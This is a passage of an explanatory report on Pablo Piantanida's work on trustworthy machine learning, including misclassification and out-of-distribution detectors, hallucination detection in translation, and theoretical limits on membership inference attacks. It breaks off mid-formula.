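# Pablo Piantanida on trustworthy AI as a safety problem

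## Who Piantanida is and what he counts as AI safety

Pablo Piantanida is an information theorist who works on the reliability and privacy of machine-learning systems. Information theory is the mathematical study of how much information a signal can carry and how far it can be compressed or protected from noise. He took his first degrees at the University of Buenos Aires in 2003 and his doctorate at Université Paris-Sud, in Orsay, in 2007. That October he joined Supélec, an engineering school that later became part of CentraleSupélec, and according to CentraleSupélec's *Juan-Pablo Piantanida* he started as an associate professor of network information theory. His early research was on the limits and security of communication, including distributed compression, feedback and the generation of secret keys. He took up machine learning later. He spent 2018–19 as a visiting researcher at Mila,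 the Quebec AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, and his personal site now lists his fields as machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing. According to *ILLS International Laboratory on Learning Systems*, an entry in the French register RNSR, he has directed that laboratory in Montréal since 1 January 2022. Its partners are the CNRS (France's national research centre), CentraleSupélec, Université Paris-Saclay, Mila, McGill University and the École de technologie supérieure (ÉTS).

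Piantanida's views on safety appear mostly in a lecture abstract, a slide deck, profiles on institutional websites, and co-authored technical papers. No long interview about them has surfaced, nor has any statement by him on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. This report therefore infers what he counts as AI safety from the problems he groups under the word "safety", which are fairly concrete.

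### One retinal scan

In his slides *Information-Theoretic Methods in Data Sciences*, Piantanida (2022) gave the example of a neural network that reads photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The clinic trusts the prediction if the network's confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise, a human reads the scan.

Suppose the network has two labels, "disease" and "no disease". For each scan it outputs two numbers that sum to one, say 0.03 for disease and 0.97 for no disease (invented numbers). These are the softmax probabilities, and the larger one usually serves as the confidence. A score of 0.97 means a 97 per cent chance that the eye is healthy only if the network is well calibrated, that is, if about 97 in every 100 scans with this score show healthy eyes.

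The score and the threshold together make a rejection rule. With a threshold of 0.90, the clinic accepts the network's reading of the scan above, while a scan that scores 0.62 against 0.38 goes to the doctor. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would send the doctor more of the network's mistakes, but also more of its correct readings. A high enough threshold would send every scan to the doctor, which would make the network pointless.

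The dangerous case is a patient who has the disease but whose scan scores 0.97 for "no disease". This rule accepts that wrong prediction. A better rule would need a score that separates right answers from wrong ones more cleanly than raw confidence does.

Then there are scans unlike anything the network learned from. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different probability distribution than the training data. In the slides' notation, with x for the input and y for its label, the distribution p(y, x) at test time differs from the one in training. The slides list several ways for this to happen, and each has a plausible version in an eye clinic:

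- **Covariate shift.** The clinic buys a new camera. The images look different, so p(x) changes, but the same image would still call for the same diagnosis.
- **Label shift.** The network moves to a hospital where far more patients have the disease. The share of each label, p(y), changes, while sick eyes look as they always did.
- **Open-set recognition.** A patient has some third condition that neither label covers.

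The last of these shows why softmax probabilities are a poor warning signal. They must sum to one over the network's labels, so the network cannot output "neither". Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting wrong predictions, because the network may classify a scan from the new camera correctly and misclassify an ordinary one. A clinic that tests only for unfamiliar inputs will miss errors on ordinary scans.

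### The argument of December 2021

Piantanida states the agenda most compactly in SystemX's *Information-Theoretic Methods for Secure Machine Learning* (2021), the announcement of a webinar he gave on 15 December 2021 for SystemX, a French technology research institute. His abstract begins with the premise that deep learning models are "bad at signalling failure" because they tend to make predictions with high confidence. He says this is a problem in critical systems such as healthcare and self-driving cars, and wherever the data a model is used on differ from its training data. He therefore sees a "pressing need" to understand when people should trust a prediction, to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and adversarial attacks (inputs deliberately altered to cause an error), and to make models more robust to natural changes in the data.

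His premise, as worded, is a little too weak for the conclusion, because a classifier that is right 99 times in 100 should be confident. The argument needs the stronger claim that confidence also stays high on wrong answers and unusual inputs. The abstract has no evidence for that, but the slides he showed six weeks later do.

In the second half of the abstract, Piantanida describes "another difficulty". Many applications train on sensitive records, such as lifestyle choices, medical diagnoses, purchase logs, genetic markers and biometric features. The owner of the trained software then sells it or lets outsiders query it. Either way, outsiders gain access to software that still contains traces of those records, hidden among a very large number of parameters. Piantanida calls it a fundamental question how much they can extract, and he promises tools to "understand and quantify the information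 leakage of trained software". He takes up this question in his later work on membership inference, which means working out from a trained model whether a given record was in its training data.

The two halves concern different people, as a silent misreading harms the patient whose eye the network is examining, while a leak harms the patients whose scans it was trained on. Fixing one problem does not fix the other, since a network with a perfect rejection rule could still leak its training records. Piantanida does not say what connects them, but the most likely link is mathematical, because both concern how much one thing reveals about another. The first is about how much a network's output reveals about whether that output is wrong, and the second is about how much its parameters reveal about its training data.

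### The slides of January 2022

On 26 January 2022, Piantanida spoke to statisticians and computer scientists at a Paris-Saclay workshop and titled one part of the talk "Critical Problems in Safety AI". In it he gave evidence for the December premise. He cited ImageNet-C, a test set of photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich corrupted at increasing levels of intensity, and a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues of how networks perform as such corruption increases. Accuracy falls, as expected, but the networks' uncertainty estimates also get worse, which leads to "overconfident mistakes". Another slide shows images from Nguyen and colleagues that people cannot recognise but that a network classified with more than 99 per cent confidence.

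None of these results is his own, and all of them concern image classifiers from the 2010s. They make the stronger premise quite secure for those classifiers. It would need to be tested separately for language models, which produce text instead of choosing from a short list of labels.

His slides describe the ideal as a model that people trust when an input is close to the training distribution and distrust as inputs move away from it. His applications suggest how this might happen in practice. A self-driving car may have to handle night, rain, roadworks, or a suburb after training downtown, and a program that classifies genomic sequences may be given a class that was absent from its training data. For a system that predicts deaths from health records, he asked how accuracy and uncertainty vary across subgroups of patients. This is a slightly different concern, because a model can be well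 calibrated on average but badly calibrated for some subgroups.

The rest of the talk covered methods from his group, including DOCTOR, which detects wrong predictions, and Igeood, which detects unfamiliar inputs. The talk did not cover training-data leaks, which took up half of the December abstract. "Safety AI" in this talk means uncertainty and robustness, and does not include privacy.

On a closing slide, Piantanida complained that researchers tend to fixate on performance metrics such as accuracy, which give an incomplete picture. He granted that errors are common and added the line that best sums up his position, "AI models that know when they are wrong are more useful". This is a modest claim, because "know" need only mean that a score computed from the model is reliably worse when the answer is wrong. The score doesn't reduce the number of mistakes the model makes, but it lets somebody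 find out about them in time.

That gain depends on someone being able to take over when the network rejects an input. In the retinal clinic, a rejected scan waits for a doctor, who may well do better than the network on the hard cases. A car at speed on an unfamiliar road has a much worse fallback, because the passenger may be asleep and stopping is not always safe. The slides treat both as applications of the same idea, which is fair for the detection problem but leaves out a good deal about safety as a whole, since the value of a rejection depends on what happens after it.

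### Why he expects theory to help

Piantanida writes on his site that he is interested in developing "rigorous techniques based on information measures and concepts" for safe and trustworthy AI. He explains why he expects such techniques to work in the first part of the 2022 slides, where he goes back to Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory in 1948.

Shannon asked how fast one can send messages over a noisy channel while keeping the chance of error as small as one likes. His answer was the channel's capacity C, the largest possible value of the mutual information I(X; Y), which measures how much one can learn about the input X from the output Y. A companion result gives the rate R(D) needed to describe a source so that it can be reproduced with distortion of at most D. Together they give the condition R(D) < C, which Piantanida presents as necessary and sufficient for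 reliable communication. His slide includes the line "Nothing is more practical than a good theory". Engineers learned from this theory which designs could not work and what a good code had to look like.

He describes the learning theory of Vapnik and Chervonenkis in almost the same words, as an "ingenious formulation" that led to necessary and sufficient conditions, this time for learning from data by minimising error. The parallel suggests that he would like a similar result for uncertainty, a condition engineers could use to determine when error detection is possible at all, rather than a series of detectors that each do well on some benchmark. The slides contain no such theorem. He ends by asking how to find an "appropriate and universal way to measure and to detect model uncertainty", and he lists as an open question whether information measures are fundamental to learning problems.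 He has little doubt, though, that studying such questions will be central to future learning methods.

The retinal example shows where the difficulty lies. Shannon's measure of uncertainty is the entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

with the sum running over the labels. For the scan that scored 0.62 against 0.38 it comes to about 0.96 bits, close to the maximum of one bit for two labels. For the scan that scored 0.97 against 0.03 it is about 0.19 bits. So far the entropy agrees with common sense. But it takes the probabilities as given, and if the network has put 0.97 on the wrong label, the entropy is just as low as for a correct reading. Piantanida seems well aware of this kind of limit, since he calls it "fundamentally important" to study other measures of information whose properties suit learning better. His case for theory is thus a bet by analogy. Communication engineering got its limits from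 one well-chosen quantity, and learning may or may not have an equivalent.

### The laboratory's words and his own

Texts about ILLS are easy to mistake for statements by its director, Piantanida. One that comes close, though he did not sign it, is a project description from Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that funds research partnerships. The project involved members and visitors of the then "incoming" laboratory, with six supervisors, three doctoral students and a postdoctoral fellow. It concerned how to detect errors in image segmentation (the task of marking which pixels belong to which object), learn more with less data, and quantify the information leakage of trained software. Error detection and leakage match the two halves of Piantanida's December abstract, while learning from less data is about efficiency and has no obvious tie to safety. The description's promise of "rigorous techniques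 for building safe and trustworthy AI systems" is nearly identical to a sentence on his personal site, so either he contributed to the description or the group shared a stock phrase.

McGill University (2022) announced the laboratory in more general terms on 26 April 2022. McGill Reporter's *International lab dedicated to artificial intelligence kicks off in Montreal* lists five research themes: the foundations of AI, machine learning on real-time data, robust autonomous systems, language and speech processing, and applications in computer vision and in signal and information processing. Only the third theme's name relates to safety, and privacy is not on the list. The article quotes officials of McGill, ÉTS, the CNRS, Paris-Saclay and CentraleSupélec, but not Piantanida. The French press release, CentraleSupélec's *Un laboratoire international d'intelligence artificielle voit le jour à Montréal*,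 adds the aim of making the use of machine-learning algorithms secure, which the English version lacks. CNRS likewise says the laboratory's purpose is to develop mathematical tools that improve these algorithms and "make their use more secure". This wording is closer to Piantanida's own, but it comes from the institutions that fund the laboratory.

Piantanida used the labels "secure machine learning", "Safety AI" and "safe and trustworthy AI systems" at about the same time, rather than moving from the first in 2021 to the second in 2022 and then to the third. He seems to have chosen among them by audience. The biography that SystemX printed in December 2021 already lists "security of learning systems (safety AI, privacy, fairness)", which makes safety a branch of security, and the Mitacs text used "safe and trustworthy" before the laboratory opened.

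His Mila profile, *Pablo Piantanida*, has changed more clearly. An earlier version, written in the first person, still had the sentence about safe and trustworthy AI systems. The current version is in the third person and drops that sentence. His research topics still include "AI Safety" and now also include multi-agent systems. The profile now focuses on how an AI system should decide what information to acquire, "which evidence to trust, when to communicate, and when to defer". It also says he asks when more data, computation or interaction improves a decision enough to be worthwhile.

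The retinal slide already included deferral, and the threshold in that clinic is a small case of the question about cost, since deferred cases take up the doctor's time. The newer part is a system that gathers its own evidence and exchanges it with others before it answers. The French text of Mila's *Pablo Piantanida* has "quand s'abstenir" (when to abstain) where the English has "when to defer". Deferring, unlike abstaining, requires someone to hand the case to.

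## Detecting wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs

Between 2021 and 2023, Piantanida and his co-authors proposed three scores meant to improve on raw confidence: DOCTOR and Igeood, which he presented in his 2022 talk, and Rel-U, a later detector of wrong predictions. All three work on an already trained classifier. Most of their tests used small image classifiers, so they belong to the period before large language models dominated the field.

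### DOCTOR

In *DOCTOR*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) began with an ideal detector, which is given the true probability Pe(x) that the classifier's label for each input x is wrong. The best possible rule rejects x whenever Pe(x)/(1 − Pe(x)) exceeds a threshold. They also proved that, even for this detector, the share of right answers it rejects plus the share of wrong answers it accepts is at least one minus the total variation distance between the distributions of inputs the classifier gets right and inputs it gets wrong. (That distance is 1 when the two distributions don't overlap and 0 when they are identical.) Piantanida admires this sort of limit in Shannon's work, but nobody can compute this one for a real network because the distributions are unknown.

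DOCTOR therefore replaces Pe with 1 − g, where g is the sum of the squares of the network's softmax probabilities. 1 − g is the chance that two labels drawn independently from those probabilities would differ. DOCTOR rejects a prediction when (1 − g)/g exceeds a threshold.

A network with three labels might output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for one image and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for another. The top probability is 0.6 for both, so a rule based on confidence alone treats them the same. For the first image, g is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, and the ratio is 0.54/0.46, or about 1.17. For the second, g is 0.44 and the ratio is about 1.27. With a threshold of 1.2, DOCTOR accepts the first prediction and rejects the second, because the second's remaining probability is spread more evenly.

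This advantage disappears when there are only two labels. The second probability is one minus the first, so g rises whenever the top probability rises, and both scores rank inputs in the same order. In the retinal clinic, DOCTOR would make the same decisions as a suitable confidence threshold.

Granese and colleagues measured the false rejection rate at 95%, which is the share of correct predictions a rule rejects when its threshold catches 95 per cent of the wrong ones. They also tested a variant of DOCTOR that uses only the top probability p and rejects when (1 − p)/p is too large. These are their results, in per cent, when the detector has only the network's outputs:

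| Test data | Top probability | DOCTOR | Variant using only the top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 18.2 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (the same, 100 classes) | 40.5 | 40.6 | 40.6 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 45.8 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 38.6 | 38.6 | 39.7 |
| Amazon Fashion reviews | 50.1 | 27.1 | 26.3 |
| Amazon Software reviews | 86.6 | 73.2 | 73.2 |
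| IMDb film reviews | 61.7 | 54.2 | 54.4 |

DOCTOR hardly helps on images, and it also rejects many correct answers. The CIFAR-10 network is right 95 per cent of the time, so it makes about 500 mistakes in 10,000 images. To catch 475 of those mistakes, DOCTOR also rejects about 1,700 correct answers.

The apparent gain on Amazon Fashion reviews, a drop from 50.1 to 27.1 per cent, is very probably an artefact of measurement. The variant in the last column uses the same information as the first column, and every threshold on (1 − p)/p corresponds to a threshold on p, so the two columns should be identical, yet they differ by almost 24 points. The IMDb results also suggest an artefact, since those reviews have only two labels and all three scores should therefore tie. The most likely cause is the grid of thresholds that Granese and colleagues tried for each method. In their appendix, DOCTOR's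 false rejection rate on CIFAR-10 is 91.6 per cent with 10 thresholds, 53.1 with 1,000 and 18.4 with 10,000.

Changing the input produced a more believable gain. If the detector can compute gradients through the network, it can nudge every pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the rejection score, then score the nudged image. This helps when wrong predictions respond to the nudge differently from right ones. DOCTOR's false rejection rate fell from 17.9 to 13.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 40.6 to 35.7 per cent on CIFAR-100. But the variant that uses only the top probability reached 13.4 and 36.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from the nudge and little from the sum of squares.

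### What the error bound is worth

DOCTOR does come with a theorem. For every input, Granese and colleagues showed that

(1 − √g) − Δ ≤ Pe ≤ (1 − g) + Δ, with Δ = 2√(2·KL).

KL is the KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the network's, a measure of how far apart they are that equals zero when they agree. If the network's probabilities are exactly right, Δ is zero, and the chance of error for the output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) must lie between 0.32 and 0.54. It is in fact 0.40. (Piantanida's 2022 slides print 1 − √g on both sides, which would wrongly fix it at 0.32.)

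However, Δ grows quickly with the KL divergence. It reaches 1 when the divergence is 1/8, and from there on the theorem permits any error probability from zero to one. If the retinal network gives a scan a 3 per cent chance of disease when the true chance is 15 per cent, the divergence is about 0.129, which is already enough to make the bound uninformative. The bound therefore fails when the network is overconfident, which is the case that worries the clinic.

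Some of this width is unnecessary. The proof relies on Pinsker's inequality, whose standard form gives Δ = √(KL/2), a quarter of the published width. For the same scan, this would cap the chance of error at about 31 per cent, which a doctor could use. But the clinic would have to know the KL divergence, which it couldn't calculate without the true probabilities.

Granese and colleagues try to get around this with the network's average log loss, which is at least as large as the average KL divergence. If the loss is small, Δ must be small for most inputs. But to guarantee by this argument that Δ is below 1 on 95 per cent of inputs, the loss would have to be below 0.00625. A network that errs on 5 per cent of inputs has a loss of at least 0.035, because whenever it picks the wrong label, the right one has a probability of at most one half. With the tighter inequality, the loss only has to be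 below 0.1, which a good network might achieve.

The theory behind DOCTOR thus gives a reason to use the rule but doesn't prove that it works, and Piantanida seems to agree. In the workshop talk *Decoding Misclassification Errors through Model Prediction Diversity* (2024), Piantanida listed three limitations. DOCTOR's "statistical capabilities and limitations are not known", it does badly with many classes, and it cannot use validation samples (labelled examples held back from training).

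### Why nobody can certify the probabilities

The same slides include a theorem that explains why the unknown KL divergence is an obstacle. The statement comes from Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, and the slide credits Donoho (1988) with similar arguments for the proof. Barber considers data with two labels and asks for a confidence interval for the true probability of one of them, such as the probability that a patient with a given scan has the disease. The interval must be "distribution-free", meaning that it contains the true probability with a chosen confidence, for example 90 per cent, whatever the distribution of the data.

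Barber proved that such intervals have a minimum average length that does not depend on the sample size. On a scale from 0 to 1, a 90 per cent interval must be at least 0.9 long on average if every patient has a 50 per cent chance of disease, and at least 0.15 long if every patient has a 3 per cent chance.

The theorem assumes that no exact input has positive probability, so the clinic never sees the same scan twice and gets only one label for each. Suppose every patient has a 50 per cent chance of disease. The data would look the same if half the patients were certain to have the disease and half were certain not to, with the two groups scattered so finely among the scans that no pattern showed. A method that has to be valid in both cases cannot report a narrow interval around 0.5, because in the second case each patient's true probability is either 0 or 1.

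Piantanida headed his slide "Distribution-Free Object Learning is Not Feasible", where the "object" is the true label probabilities. The heading is a little stronger than the theorem, because an estimate of the probabilities may still be excellent. But the clinic cannot prove this from data alone. It also needs an assumption, such as that similar scans have similar chances of disease. Smoothness assumptions like this let the intervals shrink. The theorem still has a serious consequence for DOCTOR, because a distribution-free way to certify a small KL divergence for individual inputs would amount to a short interval around the true probability.

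Piantanida later covers conformal prediction, which has a less demanding goal than estimating a probability. It outputs a set of labels, such as {healthy}, {disease} or both, that is guaranteed to contain the right label at least 90 per cent of the time. The guarantee holds for any distribution, provided that new patients come from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

The 90 per cent coverage is only an average over patients. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. A method that always outputs {healthy} is right for the other 900, so it has 90 per cent coverage but misses every sick patient. No sensible conformal method would do this, but the guarantee alone does not exclude it. Barber adds that when the labels are inherently noisy, the only set with guaranteed coverage will often be the one that contains both labels, from which the doctor learns nothing. The guarantee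 also stops holding when the clinic switches to its new camera.

### Learning which confusions matter

Rel-U responds to the other two limits on Piantanida's list. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, noted that DOCTOR gives every pair of labels the same weight. Its quantity 1 − g adds up the products of the probabilities for every pair of different labels. Rel-U learns the weights from a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples. A pair gets a large weight if the network tends to split its probability between those two labels when it is wrong, and a weight of zero if it does so mostly when it is right. A formula gives the best weights, so the network needs no further training.

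On CIFAR-10, one of their networks confused cats with dogs 56 times on the validation images and never confused cats with ships. With invented weights of 1 for the cat and dog pair and 0.1 for every other pair, an output of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for ship scores 0.378. Swapping the dog and ship probabilities lowers the score to 0.162, whereas DOCTOR gives both outputs the same score.

Dadalto and colleagues compared the methods on 20 combinations of network, dataset and training procedure. They measured the share of wrong predictions a detector accepts when it accepts 95 per cent of the right ones. This reverses the measure used in the table above, so the figures are not comparable. Rel-U beat DOCTOR in 15 cases, tied in three and lost in two. Many of the wins were tiny, such as 14.1 against 14.3 per cent. The largest gain and the largest loss both came from networks trained with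 Mixup, which blends images. On one such network, Rel-U accepted 19.0 per cent of wrong predictions against DOCTOR's 26.8, but on another it accepted 37.6 per cent against 24.5. This suggests that the learned weights are not very stable.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, DOCTOR missed 76.0 per cent of the errors and Rel-U 51.7 per cent, mostly because the network tested was badly calibrated. Dadalto and colleagues corrected the calibration by rescaling the network's outputs with a single number, a much simpler method than Rel-U. DOCTOR then missed 55.4 per cent of the errors and Rel-U 53.0 per cent.

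Rel-U doesn't help the retinal clinic either, because two labels make only one pair, and its single weight multiplies every score by the same number. With any number of labels, Rel-U gives a score of zero to a prediction that puts all its probability on one label, so none of these detectors can flag a wrong prediction made with complete certainty.

### Igeood and unfamiliar inputs

For unfamiliar inputs, Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *Igeood*, used the Fisher-Rao distance. This is the length of the shortest path between two probability distributions, in a geometry where a step counts for more if it makes the distributions easier to tell apart. For two lists of softmax probabilities p and q it is

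d(p, q) = 2 arccos(Σ √(p·q)),

which runs from 0 for identical lists to π for lists with no label in common. A move from 0.01 to 0.03 covers a distance of about 0.15, while a move from 0.49 to 0.51 covers only 0.04. That seems right, since the first triples the chance of a rare event and the second barely changes anything.

Igeood computes a typical output for each class from the training data, then adds up the distances from a new output to all of them. If there are ten classes and the typical outputs are close to certain, the total is about 28.3 for a completely confident output and about 25.0 for one spread evenly over all ten classes. Igeood therefore treats an input with a low total as unfamiliar.

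So the score again measures how concentrated the probabilities are and, as one would expect, it performs much like its rivals. Averaged over six pairings of network and training set, Igeood detected 51.6 per cent of the unfamiliar inputs when it accepted 95 per cent of the familiar ones. The energy score, a simple formula on the network's raw outputs, detected 51.1 per cent, and the top probability detected 44.9 per cent.

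For cases where a network's inner layers are accessible, Gomes and colleagues modelled each layer's features (the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer) as bell curves, one per class, and measured Fisher-Rao distances between the curves. Their method, Igeood, caught 92.9 per cent of unfamiliar inputs, compared with 81.1 per cent for the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from a class average relative to their usual spread.

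That result depended on 1,000 examples from the same dataset of unfamiliar images used for the test. Both methods could be tuned on these examples, and Igeood also used them to estimate what unfamiliar features look like. When the only tuning data were familiar images and versions of them altered to fool the network, the scores were 79.5 and 77.0 per cent, and Igeood scored lower than Mahalanobis on three of the six pairings. The second comparison is more realistic, because a clinic that already had 1,000 scans of the unknown condition could add it as a third label.

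### The critique of 2025

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this weakness is inherent in the methods. Detectors based on outputs measure how uncertain the network's choice of label is, while those based on features measure how unusual the network's representation of the input is. Neither measurement establishes whether the input comes from a different distribution, which is what the user wants to know. For example, an ordinary but ambiguous scan produces an uncertain prediction, while a scan of a disease absent from the training data may share the features that separate "disease" from "no disease" and produce a confident one.

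Their experiments support this. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that distinguish them. In another test, on networks trained on ImageNet, they kept only the combinations of features that best distinguished a given set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones. This raised the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average, but the combinations that worked for one set made detection worse on others.

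This fits Igeood's results fairly well, because the large gains appeared when the method had examples of the inputs it had to detect. Li and colleagues also examined larger models, ensembles, an extra "unseen" class and training on sample outliers, and concluded that none of these removes the mismatch. They add that the plain top probability remains highly competitive on current benchmarks, despite nearly a decade of work on more complex scores.

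Their argument has less force against DOCTOR and Rel-U, because checking whether the network is unsure between its labels is a reasonable way to catch mistakes on ordinary scans. One can also defend imperfect detection of unfamiliar inputs on practical grounds, since a detector that catches 79.5 per cent of them is better than none, whatever it measures. But that defence holds only if unfamiliar inputs in the clinic resemble those in the benchmark. Li and colleagues' dog example shows how badly detection can fail when they don't, and the clinic cannot check in advance.

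Piantanida conceded much of this in his 2024 list of open problems, where he asked for better benchmarks of natural data drift and a "theoretically sound" link between Rel-U's distances and actual errors. All these scores also assume a fixed list of labels, which a model that writes free text does not have.

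## Hallucination, privacy leakage and auditing

Although a translation system writes one word at a time and most sentences have many acceptable translations, Piantanida and his colleagues approached its worst errors much as they had approached misclassified photographs. They looked for a number, computed from the model itself, that differs when the output is wrong.

### Translations that ignore their source

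*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022), which Piantanida co-wrote, presents a detector for hallucinations, which are translations whose content is detached from the source sentence. The detector uses cross-attention, the weights a model assigns to the source's words and punctuation marks before it writes each word of the translation. The weights sum to one and are larger for items that matter more for the next word. Their average over the whole translation also sums to one and indicates which parts of the source the model used. In many hallucinations, most of the weight is on a few irrelevant items, such as the full stop.

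The simplest version of the detector compares this list with perfectly even attention. Suppose a source of four items gets made-up weights of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.90, with the 0.90 on the full stop. The score is half the sum of the absolute differences from the even weight of 0.25, or 0.65. Weights of 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20 score 0.10.

Evenly spread attention is a somewhat arbitrary standard, since a good translation may draw on some words more than others. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore also stored the attention lists of the 250,000 translations with the highest scores on an automatic quality metric. For a new translation, the detector takes up to 1,000 of these lists from translations of similar length and computes the Wasserstein distance to each. This distance, which comes from the mathematics of optimal transport, is the least work needed to turn one list into the other, where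 moving weight further along the sentence takes more work. The score is the average of the four smallest distances, so a translation counts as normal if it resembles just a few good ones. The final detector, Wass-Combo, uses the even-attention score when that is extreme and the score from the stored translations otherwise.

They tested it on 3,415 German-to-English translations in which human annotators had marked the hallucinations. The table shows the percentage of other translations that each detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 90 per cent of the hallucinations.

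| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached | Repeated words or phrases | Strongly detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wass-Combo | 47.6 | 3.6 | 41.4 | 64.6 |
| The translation model's own confidence | 59.0 | 4.6 | 73.0 | 65.4 |
| LaBSE (a separate model) | 26.9 | 0.5 | 50.3 | 28.9 |

Nearly all of Wass-Combo's advantage over plain confidence comes from translations that get stuck repeating themselves. LaBSE, which was trained on more than 20 billion sentences and compares the meaning of source and translation, did much better overall. But it takes more compute, while Wass-Combo uses only numbers the translation model already produces.

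A false alarm rate of 47.6 per cent is too high for most uses. Guerreiro and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, which only 1 per cent of ordinary translations exceed. At that threshold, the detector still flagged most of the fully detached hallucinations, but some of the strongly detached ones scored like ordinary translations. No theorem limits how often this happens, because optimal transport supplies a well-defined distance but the link between that distance and hallucination is empirical.

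The detector is now outdated. It was built for translation models with separate cross-attention, which most chatbots lack, and it needs a source text, which a question about somebody's birthday doesn't have.

Piantanida does not seem to have called hallucination a safety problem. The paper warns that hallucinations harm "user trust" and calls for "security mechanisms". Neither his 2021 abstract for SystemX nor his Mila profile mentions hallucination. It would fit his 2022 use of "Safety AI" well enough, since a hallucinating translator fails without signalling it, but that is an inference from his definition.

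### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) open *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with an example in which they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three wrong dates.

Their explanation turns writing into a classification problem. Mix true statements with an equal number of random errors, and ask which are valid. Any language model can serve as the classifier, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

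err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv is the classifier's error rate, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. A model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones must therefore generate false ones, unless δ is large. This holds even if the training data contain no errors.

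For facts with no pattern behind them, the bound depends on the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays do, one should expect a base model (one not yet trained further to be helpful) to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples the correction is about 0.90, which is larger than the 20 per cent, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate. With 100 million it is about 0.015, and the guaranteed error rate is about 18 per cent, minus δ. The 20 per cent figure is therefore a fair approximation for the very large collections that language models learn from.

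Good calibration, which the retinal clinic wanted in its network, leads to errors here when a model has to give a single answer. A calibrated model that has no information about a birthday sensibly gives each date a probability of about 1/365, but if it has to write down one date, that date is very likely to be wrong. A rule that rejected answers with such low probability would prevent the false statement, so Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable. A system that looks up questions in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates.

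They blame grading for the fact that models keep guessing after further training. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose to state a confidence target t in each question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80 per cent sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, and should abstain. At t = 0.5 it can expect 0.6 points and should answer. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

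This exam works like the clinic's rejection rule. It rewards a model for estimating its own confidence well but doesn't provide a way to get a good estimate, so the proposal complements detectors rather than replacing them. Piantanida's recent work on uncertainty also addresses scoring. ECUAS, a family of metrics listed on his Mila profile, scores a system's predictions and its uncertainty estimates together.

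The theory does not fully account for truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, which the 2025 paper extends, a fact is any statement that the training documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it wrote something true that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes that all the training text is valid. Its proof therefore does not cover falsehoods that a model has learned from its training data, although Kalai and colleagues discuss them and expect them to make the problem worse.

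### A limit on every attack

Piantanida's work on privacy has the firmest theory of the three areas. *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida, 2023) narrowed his 2021 question about leaks to whether a particular record was in the training data. For the retinal clinic, a yes would reveal that somebody was a patient there.

They describe the attack as a game. In its simplest form, a coin flip decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker also sees the network's parameters, and may know the training algorithm and how records are distributed in the population. Blind guessing is right half the time. Membership inference security is then

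2 × (1 − accuracy of the best possible attack).

The measure is 1 if no attack beats guessing, 0.8 if the best attack is right 60 per cent of the time, and 0 if the best attack is always right. The general definition also allows for uneven odds and for giving extra weight to correctly identifying members.

The definition covers the best possible attack, even if nobody has invented it yet. This matters because a better attack might still succeed when every known one fails. Aubinais and colleagues proved that the security equals 1 − Δ. In the coin-flip game, Δ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the parameters paired with a training record and that of the parameters paired with a fresh record. (Total variation distance also set the limit for DOCTOR's ideal detector.) If replacing one patient's record hardly changes the parameters, the two distributions are close and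 no attacker can do much better than guessing.

The theorem confirms that overfitting is dangerous. When a model predicts a continuous quantity, such as blood sugar, its security falls to zero as its error on the training data approaches zero, because a network that reproduces a noisy measurement to many decimal places has almost certainly seen it before. In a simulation by Aubinais and colleagues, the loss after 2,500 training steps was below one millionth on every training record and on almost no fresh ones, so an attacker would only have to check the loss to tell the two apart.

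There is also a guarantee in the other direction. If a record can take only finitely many values, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then the security of any training algorithm, however leaky, is at least

1 − C/(2√n), with C = Σ √(p(1 − p)),

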